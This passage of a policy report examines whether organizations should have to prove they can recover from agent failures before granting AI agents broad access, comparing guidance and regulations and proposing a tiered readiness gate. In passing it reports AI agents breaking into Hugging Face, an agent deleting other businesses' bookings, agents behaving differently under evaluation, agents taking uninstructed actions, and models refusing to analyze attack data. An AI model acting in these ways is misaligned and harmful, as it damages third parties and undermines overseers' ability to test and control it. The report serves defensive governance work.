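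Finally, all of these organizations had people who could do some of the work without computers. PwC found that the parts of the health service still using paper records were arguably the best equipped to keep treating patients. Maersk's staff moved most of its cargo using manual processes. A company that has handed its invoices to agents may no longer have anyone who knows how to process them, in which case invoice processing would stop entirely when its systems were shut down. Before choosing a recovery time objective for invoice processing, the company should find out how many invoices its remaining staff can process in a day without the agent.

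## What current guidance, standards and law require

Published guidance on AI agents mostly covers how to limit what they can do, with much less on how quickly an organization should be able to recover from an incident involving one. Recovery requirements come mainly from laws for banks, hospitals and essential services, which apply whether or not an organization uses agents. Many sources therefore recommend giving agents identities with limited permissions, but almost none cover replacing large numbers of credentials quickly.

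### The six agencies' prerequisites

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies published their guidance in May 2026. Appendix A lists 18 security prerequisites for an organization to consider before introducing agents. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Items in Appendix A | Nearest precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access (6 items) | Strong authentication; a framework such as zero trust or OAuth; minimum access for each role; entitlements limited to exact resources, operations and times; credentials that expire when the job ends; extra rights for a sub-task that end with it | Scoped identities |
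| Building and running the software (4) | A sandboxed environment with encryption and rate limits; secure development principles; a framework for protecting software from tampering; supply chain checks on third-party components | Immutable infrastructure, in small part |
| The application (5) | Ways to detect signs of deception; secure protocols and safe defaults; integrity checks on messages; a small application with monitored components; only components whose risks the owner understands and accepts | None |
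| The organization (3) | Existing governance policies; threat modeling; incident response plans that staff regularly test | Clean rebuild, in small part |

The six items on identity and access describe a scoped identity quite fully, but an organization could satisfy all of them and still have no way to replace its signing keys and other long-lived credentials in one operation.

The other two matches are loose. A sandbox that staff patch by hand can confine an agent, but it isn't immutable. A discussion exercise would count as a test of an incident response plan, even though it doesn't involve rebuilding any systems. Appendix A has no item on mass credential rotation, immutable infrastructure or rebuild drills.

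The main text goes somewhat further. The agencies recommend testing procedures to detect, contain and recover from the compromise of an agent. They also recommend refusing access to any agent or key missing from a trusted register, so deleting an entry would quickly shut out one agent. And they want developers to build in a way to return an agent to an earlier version known to behave well, though this would not undo the agent's changes to data.

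The agencies' most restrictive advice, in the introduction, is that organizations should never give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organization that follows this advice never has to decide what to put in place before granting broad permissions, which may be why the appendix has so little on recovery.

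Many organizations won't follow the guidance. Cybersecurity Dive noted that businesses were already racing to build AI into their work when it came out. The agencies also seem to expect agents to gain more power over time. They recommend expanding agents' access in phases and requiring human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. An agent that can delete critical records, even with approval, is doing more than low-risk work.

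After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of the Australian center, repeated the advice to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges. It said autonomy should increase only as "confidence and assurance measures mature". Its recommendations include testing, monitoring and the ability to reverse an agent's actions where necessary, but it gives no measure of when an organization is ready to give an agent more autonomy.

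SANS published a more specific readiness list after the same intrusion. According to SANS, a prepared organization can rotate every credential on a timeline it has tested, and can rebuild from code so quickly that rebuilding may be faster than investigating. SANS drew both capabilities from a debrief on a real recovery, and they are among those missing from Appendix A.

### OpenAI's expansion gate

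OpenAI published its guide for companies in August 2026, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The guide ends with seven first actions for heads of security, including what OpenAI calls an expansion gate. OpenAI advises that before a company increases an agent's reach, it should document how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. It should also confirm that someone has approved the additional authority and that monitoring and recovery arrangements are still adequate.

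Like a readiness check, the gate comes before the agent gains access, but a company can pass it with documents alone. OpenAI specifies neither a required recovery time nor a pass-or-fail test.

The drills OpenAI recommends are more practical. It tells companies to rehearse a compromised capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before allowing broad autonomy. It also tells them to write down, for each agent in production, who responds to incidents, how to stop unsafe work and what has to happen before the agent resumes. Both drills are useful, but PocketOS could have run them without discovering that its newest usable backup was three months old.

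OpenAI's guide covers recovery in much less detail. It divides incident response into four stages (stop, contain, recover and learn), and for recovery it recommends repairing whatever the agent affected. It doesn't cover immutable infrastructure or clean rebuilds, although OpenAI had begun fully rebuilding one of its research clusters only weeks earlier.

In its guide, OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest credential authority involved, so that other useful work can continue. This makes sense when one agent with well-scoped tokens misbehaves and the logs are complete. It would have been poor advice for Hugging Face, where a routine search of the logs found only a fraction of the exposed credentials. A company following the guide would need a separate plan for cases where it can't identify every exposed credential.

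### NIST's unfinished work on agents

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and federal documents on this subject have changed accordingly. The new term generally refers to the same technology as before, though in a title it can suggest that the document covers only some far more powerful future system.

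NIST's main project on security controls for AI agents has not yet produced any. The project is developing overlays, each of which selects controls from NIST's catalog for federal systems and adapts them to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a concept paper published in August 2025, proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. As of 20 October 2026, both agent overlays were still only proposed use cases. The only overlay with any text to download was for predictive AI, and that text was an annotated outline.

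The underlying catalog already covers much of recovery. All of NIST's standard security baselines for federal systems include controls for testing contingency plans and for returning a system to a known state after a compromise. None of them includes non-persistence, the control for regularly replacing system components. An overlay for agents could add that control and specify how quickly an agency must be able to replace credentials, but nobody outside NIST can tell yet whether it will do either.

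NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. It aims to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agent security and identity. So far the initiative consists of research and consultation and sets no requirements for deployers. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work isn't binding but often influences what supervisors expect and what buyers put in their contracts. A company that sells to the government may therefore be affected well before any law changes.

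The agent identity project that Booth and colleagues proposed in February is also still at the planning stage. Two members of the team have since written about agent identity, Fisher in *Back to the Future* (August 2026) and Booth in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (October 2026).

NIST may also revise its general incident response guidance, which it last updated in 2025. More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the resulting report, lists an update of that guidance among the areas for future work. It also lists clarifying who is responsible for what when an incident involves a developer, a deployer and a user, which would have helped the gym with the altered waiting list.

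### Federal practices for highly capable agents

The closest government match to the four preconditions is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices written for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents.

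They treat much of the bundle as ordinary good preparation. Their list includes least privilege, zero-trust controls, credential management, clean recovery baselines, and practice runs of response and recovery plans. They recommend single-use infrastructure for the agents themselves where possible. This resembles a disposable workspace more than a fully immutable company, but it goes further than Appendix A.

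Some of the advice addresses problems that the four preconditions leave unsolved. The agencies recommend having ways to block or terminate agents quickly. They also recommend verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work, a step OpenAI skipped after its first clean-up in July.

The practices apply to what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The agencies count instructions planted by an attacker as instructions, so a hijacked agent does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. An organization would handle a hijacking under its ordinary cybersecurity plans. In the first hours, it may not know which kind of incident it has, so its plans for both need to start with the same steps.

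### Four frameworks from outside the US government

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. For identity and privilege abuse, one of the ten risks, the list recommends limiting permissions to one task and a short time. For rogue agents, another of the risks, it recommends a fast way to disable an agent and revoke its credentials, and a trusted baseline for restoring it. These recommendations cover individual agents, not the much larger job of replacing every credential in a company or rebuilding the systems an agent damaged.

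ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how organizations manage AI in general. Its control on deployment requires an organization to document a plan and confirm that it has met the appropriate requirements before deploying. The organization largely decides what those requirements are, so an auditor could certify it whether or not they include a rebuild test. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that the organization can recover from an agent's mistakes. The older ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, is more relevant to recovery because its list of controls includes regularly tested backups.

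Singapore's government launched its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organizations to limit each agent's tools and access, give the agent an identity linked to a responsible person or department, test it before deployment and introduce it gradually. They should also be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The framework treats reversibility as a factor in assessing a task's risk, but it sets no requirement for rebuilding systems or replacing credentials across the organization.

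The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company developed AIUC-1, a standard for companies that want their agents certified and possibly insured. Certified companies need safeguards that keep an agent within its authorized privileges, along with plans for responding to security breaches and harmful outputs. The standard also requires technical testing at least every quarter, which is unusually frequent. Those tests show how well the agent resists attack and stays within its limits, but not whether the customer could restore a database that the agent deleted.

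### Financial firms in the EU and US

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets the strictest recovery duties of any document discussed here. It has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025, and it covers their computer systems whatever technology they use.

Article 11 of DORA requires firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, with lighter rules for the smallest. The tests must include cyberattacks and a switch to backup facilities. Under Article 12, a firm that restores backups using its own systems must use systems physically and logically separate from the original ones. It must then check and reconcile the data. These duties come close to requiring a tested clean rebuild, but a firm could meet them without ever practicing recovery from the loss of its main identity system.

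Firms must retest their recovery plans after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. Letting an agent administer a bank's payment servers could plausibly count as such a change, but this isn't certain, because a new administrator account doesn't alter the servers themselves. If it does count, the retest would be the closest thing in current law to a readiness check for agents, though the law doesn't clearly require the bank to finish it before the agent starts work.

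DORA is less demanding on the other preconditions. Firms must limit access to what approved activities need, and this applies to agents as well as people. Detailed rules under the act require firms to have methods for replacing lost or compromised cryptographic keys and to keep a register of certificates for important systems. These measures would help with a mass rotation, but the rules don't set a time limit for completing one. DORA also doesn't require immutable infrastructure, so a bank may repair its servers by hand as long as it can restore them.

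The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI and agents. One of the framework's six pillars is resilience, the bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from an agent's failure while critical business continues. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

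The framework sensibly sorts agents by what they can do rather than how advanced they are. But it is a guide to examiners' judgment, and it mostly describes what banks "could" or "may" need. A bank that ignores it has not necessarily broken a rule, though its examiner may well ask why.

### Essential services under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, as well as some smaller ones. Member states had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024, and many were late. Article 21 requires ten kinds of security measure, including access control, incident handling, backup management, disaster recovery and procedures for assessing whether the measures work.

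The directive leaves much of the detail open, because measures only have to be appropriate and proportionate to the risk. An agent with administrator rights increases the risk, so the measures should be stronger. A regulator could reasonably expect a hospital with such an agent to have better backups than one without. But the directive doesn't specify how much better, and an organization would probably find out only after an incident.

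The European Commission has issued more exact rules for cloud providers, data centers, managed service providers and some other digital businesses. These companies must regularly test whether they can recover from their backups, and must change credentials when they suspect a compromise. They may use shared identities only where necessary, with explicit approval and a record. The rule on shared identities was written for people, but it is consistent with giving each agent its own identity.

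Company size is an important limit on who these requirements cover. A small software company like PocketOS would probably fall outside NIS2 even if it were in the EU, although its agent could delete the bookings of many other businesses.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds little on recovery. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to do so. Article 26 requires organizations that deploy these systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, but they don't have to show that they could rebuild what it damages.

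Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Many agents with broad permissions will not count as high-risk, because the act classifies systems by what people use them for, such as hiring, credit scoring or the safe operation of critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can only read their applications. A maintenance agent with administrator access to every server at an ordinary retailer could stop the whole business, but it probably isn't high-risk, so the postponement doesn't affect it.

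### A proposed 72-hour limit for US health data

In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much stricter security rule for organizations that handle electronic health records. They would have to write procedures for restoring critical systems and data within 72 hours of losing them, test those procedures at least once a year, and maintain an inventory of their technology and a map of their network. Ireland's health service lost weeks in 2021 because it had no complete inventory.

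The 72-hour limit would be hard to meet after a serious attack. The invented company, whose clean rebuild takes 75 hours, would miss it even if everything went to plan. But the rule would apply only to critical systems, and restoring the most urgent data first could save a day. The rule would also give hospitals a reason to time a full rebuild.

Many hospitals objected to the cost, which the department estimated at about $9 billion in the first year. Industry groups asked the department to withdraw the proposal. Hospitals don't yet have to meet the 72-hour limit. The existing rule requires them to have backup and disaster recovery plans but sets no deadline for restoring service. It also treats testing as "addressable", so an organization may do something else, or nothing, if it documents a good reason.

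### The documents compared

In the table, "required" covers both legal duties and conditions for certification. "Partly" means a document covers something narrower than the precondition, and "absent" means the document has no specific provision for the precondition. The last column shows what an organization must or should test, since most of these documents are voluntary.

| Document | Scoped identities | Fast mass credential rotation | Immutable infrastructure | Clean rebuild | Proof by test |
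|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, Appendix A | Advised | Absent: expiring credentials only | Absent: sandbox only | Absent | Advised for incident response plans |
| OpenAI's guide | Advised | Absent: narrow revocation instead | Absent | Absent | Advised: response drills before broad autonomy |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Advised | Partly: credential management | Partly: single-use infrastructure | Partly: clean recovery baselines | Advised: response and recovery drills |
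| SANS | Advised | Advised | Partly: rebuilding from code | Advised | Advised: a tested timeline for rotation |
| OWASP agentic list | Advised | Partly: one agent's credentials | Absent | Partly: restoring the agent | No recovery test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | No recovery test |
| Singapore's framework | Advised | Absent | Absent | Absent | Advised for the agent, not for recovery |
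| AIUC-1 | Required | Absent | Absent | Partly: breach response plans | Required for the agent, not for recovery |
| DORA | Partly: limits on access in general | Partly: replacing compromised keys | Absent | Mostly required | Required at least yearly |
| NIS2 | Partly: access control in general | Partly: some digital businesses must change suspect credentials | Absent | Partly: backup and disaster recovery | Required for backups at some digital businesses |
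| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: backup plans are one option | No recovery test |
| Proposed US health rule | Partly: access control in general | Absent | Absent | Partly: restoring critical systems within 72 hours | Would be required yearly |

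## Whether readiness checks should be a condition of deployment

A readiness check is a test that an organization must pass before an agent receives a given level of access. Current guidance recommends parts of one, but no law clearly requires an organization to show that it can recover before its agent starts work. The case for such a requirement has five premises:

1. No organization can rule out a serious failure by an agent with broad permissions.
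2. The harm then depends on what the agent can reach and how fast the organization recovers.
3. The four preconditions reduce that harm at a bearable cost.
4. Organizations left to themselves prepare too little.
5. A check can tell a prepared organization from an unprepared one.

If all five premises are true, an organization that fails the check should not grant the access. The first is close to certain. The others are true of some agents and organizations, so the strictness of the check should depend on what the agent can do.

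### Why testing the agent is not enough

If an agent makes 500 changes a day, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one serious failure in a year is about 84%. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no worse than one in 100,000, the organization would need to run about 300,000 test changes without a serious failure.

Few organizations could run that many realistic tests, and the results might not carry over to real work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations. Attackers will also look for inputs that the tests didn't cover. Testing is still worthwhile, but organizations also need to be able to recover from an agent's failures.

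### What faster recovery is worth

Preparation reduces only the part of the harm that grows while systems are down. An organization can estimate its value:

**yearly benefit = yearly chance of a serious incident × hours of downtime saved × cost per hour**

Suppose a company would need 240 hours to recover without preparation and 75 hours with it, and that each hour of downtime costs €5,000. Preparation would save €825,000 per incident. If the chance of a serious agent incident is 2% a year, preparation is worth €16,500 a year, far less than an engineer's salary. But the same preparation also helps with recovery from ransomware and hardware failures. If the chance of any of these incidents is 10% a year, the benefit rises to €82,500 a year. With the same recovery times and 10% chance, a small firm that loses €200 an hour would gain only €3,300 a year.

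These figures are invented, but they suggest that agents alone will rarely justify the full cost of preparing. A company that already needs to be able to recover from ransomware gets most of the protection against its agents at little extra cost.

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme gives some idea of what even basic requirements cost. Launched in 2014, it certifies organizations that have five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware and prompt security updates. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, gives average costs from £1,894 for organizations with fewer than ten staff to £31,459 for those with 250 or more. At those averages, a firm with nine employees pays £210 per employee, while one with 250 pays £126. None of the five controls covers backups, mass credential rotation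 or clean rebuilds, so the four preconditions would probably cost considerably more.

### Whether organizations prepare without being told

Most organizations have not adopted even this basic scheme voluntarily. In early 2024, almost ten years after its launch, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations held a certificate, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), an analysis of government data by the security vendor CyberSmart, counts 46,245 certificates issued in the year to June 2026. Large employers received enough certificates to cover about 52% of their group, compared with only 1.4% for the smallest employers.

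Many organizations seem to get certified because of outside pressure. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed current and former certificate holders, and 35% said their main reason for first getting certified was that a contract required it. Another 17% said a customer required it, and only 16% mainly wanted to improve their own security.

An organization without a certificate may still be well prepared. Of those that had never held one, 12% said they met all five controls. But organizations are poor judges of their own readiness. Among uncertified organizations, 94% said they took cyber security seriously, compared with 96% of certificate holders, yet 72% of the uncertified ones used no other security scheme or standard. Kroll, a consultancy that sells help with such problems, also concluded from a survey it commissioned of 1,000 security decision-makers that many businesses invest too little in identity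 management and incident response.

Some companies do prepare on their own. AI more than doubled the number of code changes that Spotify merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify responded by reviewing its quality controls and changing its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse releases. A streaming service has a strong incentive to do this because its customers notice when it fails. The incentive is weaker when most of the harm falls on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The fourth premise is therefore most convincing for agents that can hurt people who had no say in deploying them.

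### What insurance claims show about Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a useful precedent because the UK government made it a condition for some of its contracts and insurers have compared certified organizations with others. Pye Tait Consulting cites claims data from 2022 in which certified organizations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a later figure of 92%. The Centre helps run the scheme, and the figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification.

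Neither figure shows how much certification itself reduced claims, because organizations that get certified were probably more careful to begin with. The bundled insurance adds more selection, because IASME's *Access to incident response included with Cyber Essentials* (2025) limits it to organizations that have a turnover under £20 million, certify their whole organization and opt in. The cover is only £25,000, so a certified firm with a larger policy elsewhere might claim on that one instead, which would make certified firms look safer than they are.

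If selection alone explained the 80% figure, certified organizations would have been one-fifth as likely as others to make a claim even without the scheme. For the 92% figure, they would have been 8% as likely. Those differences seem large, so the controls probably do some good, but their true effect could be far smaller than either figure.

Pye Tait Consulting could have dealt with this problem by surveying organizations before certification and again at least a year later. It considered that design but chose a quicker one, comparing 606 current and former certificate holders with 516 organizations that had never been certified. It also cites a 2015 study of 200 software vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, in which the five controls mitigated 99%. The study is good evidence that the controls work when an organization applies them properly, but it doesn't show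 how many certified organizations do.

### What Marsh McLennan found about security controls

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan, comes closer to testing individual requirements. Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with insurance claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

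| Control | Ratio | Companies with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce standard settings and reapply them | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| A target of fixing critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |
| A second proof of identity for remote logins | 1.25 | Not given |
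| A second proof of identity for administrators | 0.85 | Not given |

The top two controls in the table are related to immutable infrastructure and scoped identities, but the highest ratio isn't strong support because it depends on the 4% of companies without the control. If 1,000 companies had answered and 19 of the 960 with the control had an incident, four incidents among the other 40 would give a ratio of about 5, while two would give only 2.5.

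Marsh McLennan also looked at each control separately, but companies with one control tend to have others, so a control's ratio may partly reflect the rest of a company's security. Fixing critical flaws quickly should help more than fixing less severe ones quickly, but it has the lower ratio, perhaps because a company that plans to fix even less severe flaws within a week is probably well run in general. Taken literally, the ratio of 0.85 for checking administrators' logins more strictly would mean that doing so makes incidents more common, but companies at greater risk may just be more likely to do it.

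The study left out backups and response planning because it examined how often incidents happen, not how bad they are. According to an update, Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control in reducing cyber risk* (2025), companies that regularly hold response drills are 13% less likely to have a serious incident.

Drills practice the response to a break-in, but they may also help prevent one. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports the researchers' explanation that exercises often lead companies to invest in other parts of their security. If so, requiring drills would help. But if well-run companies are simply more likely to hold drills, requiring a badly run company to hold one would achieve little. The data don't show which explanation is right, and neither study measured whether drills shorten recovery, which matters most for a readiness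 check.

### Harm that no rebuild can reverse

An organization can pass a rebuild drill perfectly and still have an agent that leaks records, pays a criminal or damages other people's systems. Fast recovery hardly reduces these harms, so the second premise is only partly true for agents that can cause them.

A check for such an agent should therefore focus on limits that work before harm occurs, such as a cap on payments, an approval step or a block on sending data outside the company. Passing a rebuild drill shouldn't make up for a missing limit. The organization should also rehearse finding and warning the people affected, since that can prevent further harm.

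### When narrow permissions are enough

The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and suggest considering whether a repetitive, low-value process is needed before automating it. Narrow permissions make most of the other preconditions unnecessary for some agents. If an agent can only read a public price list and draft a weekly summary, for example, its owner shouldn't have to practice rebuilding the company's systems.

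Narrow permissions can add up to broad ones. Suppose a company has 60 agents, each with access to a different system, and a single platform issues all their credentials. Anyone who takes over the platform can reach all 60 systems. The company can treat each agent as low-risk, but it has to prepare for a takeover of the platform. A new tool or software update can also widen an agent's access after the agent passes a readiness check, so approval should cover only the permissions the agent had when it was checked.

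### What a check would mean for small organizations

A small business might be unable to meet the four preconditions and so lose the benefit of capable agents. Pye Tait Consulting found that the smallest organizations struggled with the cost, time and expertise needed to meet even the Cyber Essentials controls. A uniform check would therefore favor large companies.

Exempting small organizations would be a mistake, though. PocketOS was a small company, and its agent deleted the bookings of many other businesses. It makes more sense to base the requirements on what the agent can reach. A bakery whose agent orders flour within a weekly limit would have little to prove, while a five-person software company that holds other businesses' data would have to prove more.

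Small organizations also have less to recover. Two people could replace 40 credentials by hand in less than a day, at 20 minutes each. A small company can choose a hosting provider that offers narrowly scoped tokens and locked backups, then spend an hour testing a restore. The largest organizations often have trouble because of old hardware and software.

### How to keep a check from becoming paperwork

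Some certificate holders told Pye Tait Consulting that Cyber Essentials was a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. Others thought self-assessment without outside checks made people take the certification less seriously. A readiness check could easily become a formality too, with managers signing a form to confirm that backups exist.

Independent tests are harder for an unprepared organization to pass. In Cyber Essentials Plus, the scheme's higher level, an assessor tests a sample of the organization's systems. Marl International, a British lighting manufacturer, said the external assessment found problems that its staff could then fix. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), which covers the updated Marsh study, reports that companies now differ in how well they deploy their controls rather than in whether they have them.

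A readiness check should measure what happens in a drill, such as how many minutes pass before a revoked credential stops working. Someone outside the team should choose the date and the credential at random so that staff can't prepare the easiest case. One success is weak evidence, because a team that meets its target only 70% of the time will usually pass a single drill. It will pass three in a row only 34% of the time.

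### When staff go around the check

A strict check can do more harm than good if it drives people to use unapproved agents. Suppose a company has 100 agents, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, so it expects two incidents a year. It introduces a check that cuts the risk to 1%, but staff move 20 of the agents to private accounts, where the risk is 6%. The company now expects 0.8 incidents from the 80 approved agents and 1.2 from the other 20, which is still two in total.

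The check therefore needs to be quick for low-risk agents, perhaps less than a day. OpenAI recommends telling operators which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. The organization can also make its systems refuse agents that aren't on an approved list. This won't stop an employee from lending an agent a personal login, but it makes the approved route easier by comparison.

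### Whether passing makes people careless

An organization that trusts its ability to recover may take more risks. If it halves its recovery time but then gives agents access that doubles how often they cause outages, its expected downtime stays the same, and its risk of leaking data may grow.

Holding a Cyber Essentials certificate doesn't seem to have made organizations complacent, though the evidence is limited. When Pye Tait Consulting asked organizations to rate their concern about a successful attack from 0 to 10, certificate holders averaged 5.8, compared with 3.7 for organizations that had never been certified. Certification may have taught the holders about threats, or worried organizations may have been more likely to get certified.

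The risk is greater for a readiness check, because the reward for passing is more access for an agent. Limiting each pass to one level of access and a set period would help ensure that no one uses a scheduling agent's good result to justify letting it administer the network.

### Letting AI tools handle the recovery

AI may also make recovery so fast that a requirement to prepare becomes outdated. Some relevant evidence comes from *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report by Google's DevOps Research and Assessment program (DORA, unrelated to the EU law for financial firms with the same initials). The report had nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*).

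Teams that used more AI released software faster, but their releases were less stable, with more failures and unplanned repairs. Nathen Harvey, who leads the program, told theCUBE Research that greater use of AI in the 2024 survey was associated with both slower and less stable delivery. ADTmag's *What 2025 DORA Report Means for Developers* (2025) adds that teams using AI recover from failures more quickly. However, the survey includes recovery time in its overall measure of speed, so an improvement in overall speed doesn't prove that recovery got faster. Respondents also reported their own results, and teams that use a lot of AI may differ from other teams in many ways.

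Among respondents, 56.5% said they usually restored service within a day of a failed release, but about 15% needed more than a week. Undoing a failed release is also much easier than doing a clean rebuild. However, nearly 40% of respondents belonged to groups that combined fast delivery with stability, so good controls don't have to slow a team down.

More recent evidence is mixed. A May 2026 report from the same program concludes that AI without engineering excellence only multiplies an organization's problems, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). But *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells automated software testing, reports some improvement. In 22 million automated runs from August 2026, the success rate for companies' main code had recovered from a five-year low, and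 developers were fixing failures sooner. These failures were in builds and tests, and customers would never notice most of them.

If AI tools do speed up recovery, an organization that has them will pass its drills more easily, which is a good reason to set a time limit without prescribing how to meet it. But a tool that can replace every credential and rebuild every server has very broad permissions itself. It might also be unavailable in an emergency, as happened when commercial models refused to analyze Hugging Face's attack data. Organizations should therefore run at least one drill without AI tools. OpenAI advises limiting automated responses to containment steps that people have approved in advance.

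### Who could impose a check

| Who | What they can withhold | What they can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization itself | The agent's access | Everything, including drills | Managers who want the agent can waive the check |
| Insurers | Cover, or a lower price | Questionnaires, test records and past claims | They compete for clients, and many small firms buy little cover |
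| Customers | Contracts | Certificates and test reports | Small customers have little bargaining power |
| Standards bodies | A certificate | Evidence shown to an auditor | Certification is voluntary unless somebody else demands it |
| Regulators | Permission to operate | Whatever the law lets them inspect | Rules take years and cover only some sectors |
| Agent vendors | Features of the product | Settings and permissions within the product | They can't see the customer's whole recovery plan, and strict defaults may cost them sales |

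An organization is best placed to run the check because it knows its own systems and decides what access to grant. It also has the most obvious reason to be lenient, so the team that wants the agent should not judge the drill, and waiving the check should require a named senior manager's approval.

Insurers have imposed security requirements before. Marsh McLennan says 12 controls became minimum requirements for cyber insurance after ransomware attacks began to surge in 2019. They include tested backups and tested response plans, which overlap with the requirements for a clean rebuild. But companies fill in the insurer's questionnaire themselves and risk losing cover if they lack a control, so they have a reason to exaggerate. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, finds that insurers do influence their clients' security but warns that market realities may weaken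 this influence.

Large customers can get their suppliers to carry out readiness checks. The UK government created much of the demand for Cyber Essentials through its contracts. Private customers have been less demanding, and only 16% of the certificate holders that Pye Tait Consulting surveyed required their suppliers to be certified. A standards body could save effort by defining the drills, so that a supplier could show the same result to all its customers.

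Agent vendors could require readiness checks at small organizations that have no insurer or large customer to demand them. A vendor could make read-only access the default and refuse to turn on write access until the customer had restored a test file from backup. The product could also reject any credential that can delete backups. PocketOS would have benefited from such a warning. Vendors could add these checks much faster than governments could write a law.

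A general legal requirement seems premature, since nobody has shown that mandatory drills reduce harm from agents. A requirement is easier to justify for hospitals, banks and companies that hold many other organizations' data, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on outsiders. Regulators already require some of them to test their recovery, so adding a test before an agent gains administrator access would be a fairly small change.

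### An illustration of a tiered gate

The gate below has four levels, and each level includes the requirements of those before it. The pass marks are examples that an organization would have to adjust to its own systems.

| Level | What the agent can do | Conditions | Pass marks in a drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read non-sensitive data and draft work for a person to approve | Its own identity and a named owner | Staff stop the agent, and its credentials fail within an hour |
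| 2 | Make reversible changes in one non-critical system | Limits that the system enforces; logs and backups that the agent can't alter | Staff revoke all the agent's credentials within 15 minutes; they fix 95 of 100 planted errors and damage no more than 10 valid records |
| 3 | Read sensitive data, send money or messages, or do anything else that staff can't fully reverse | Caps on each task and on the total; human approval above them | None of 50 attempts to exceed the limits succeeds; staff identify everyone affected within 4 hours |
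| 4 | Change many systems, or any critical one | Fast mass credential rotation, immutable infrastructure, a clean rebuild and an independent way to stop every copy of the agent | Staff stop every copy within 15 minutes and replace all credentials within its reach in 4 hours; an unapproved change planted on a server is gone within a day; staff rebuild critical services on time without the usual identity system |

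The organization should choose a level based on the agent's "maximum completed effect", OpenAI's term for the most consequential thing the agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. An agent that could delete a critical database belongs at level 4, even if it normally only writes reports.

An agent can meet the pass marks and still be vulnerable. If none of 50 attempted attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, and a skilled attacker would try things the testers didn't. The organization should therefore keep adding new attacks to the tests.

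A pass could expire after six months, or sooner if the agent gains new tools or the organization replaces its identity or backup system. If the organization fails a check, the agent keeps its current level or drops to one that the organization has passed. A company with 60 similar agents at level 2 can run drills on five chosen at random each time, rather than on all 60.

### A hospital scheduling agent

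Suppose a hospital wants an agent to move outpatient appointments and send patients their new times. The agent uses only one system, which the hospital doesn't consider critical because it can run its clinics from a list of the next day's appointments printed every evening. The agent might therefore seem to belong at level 2.

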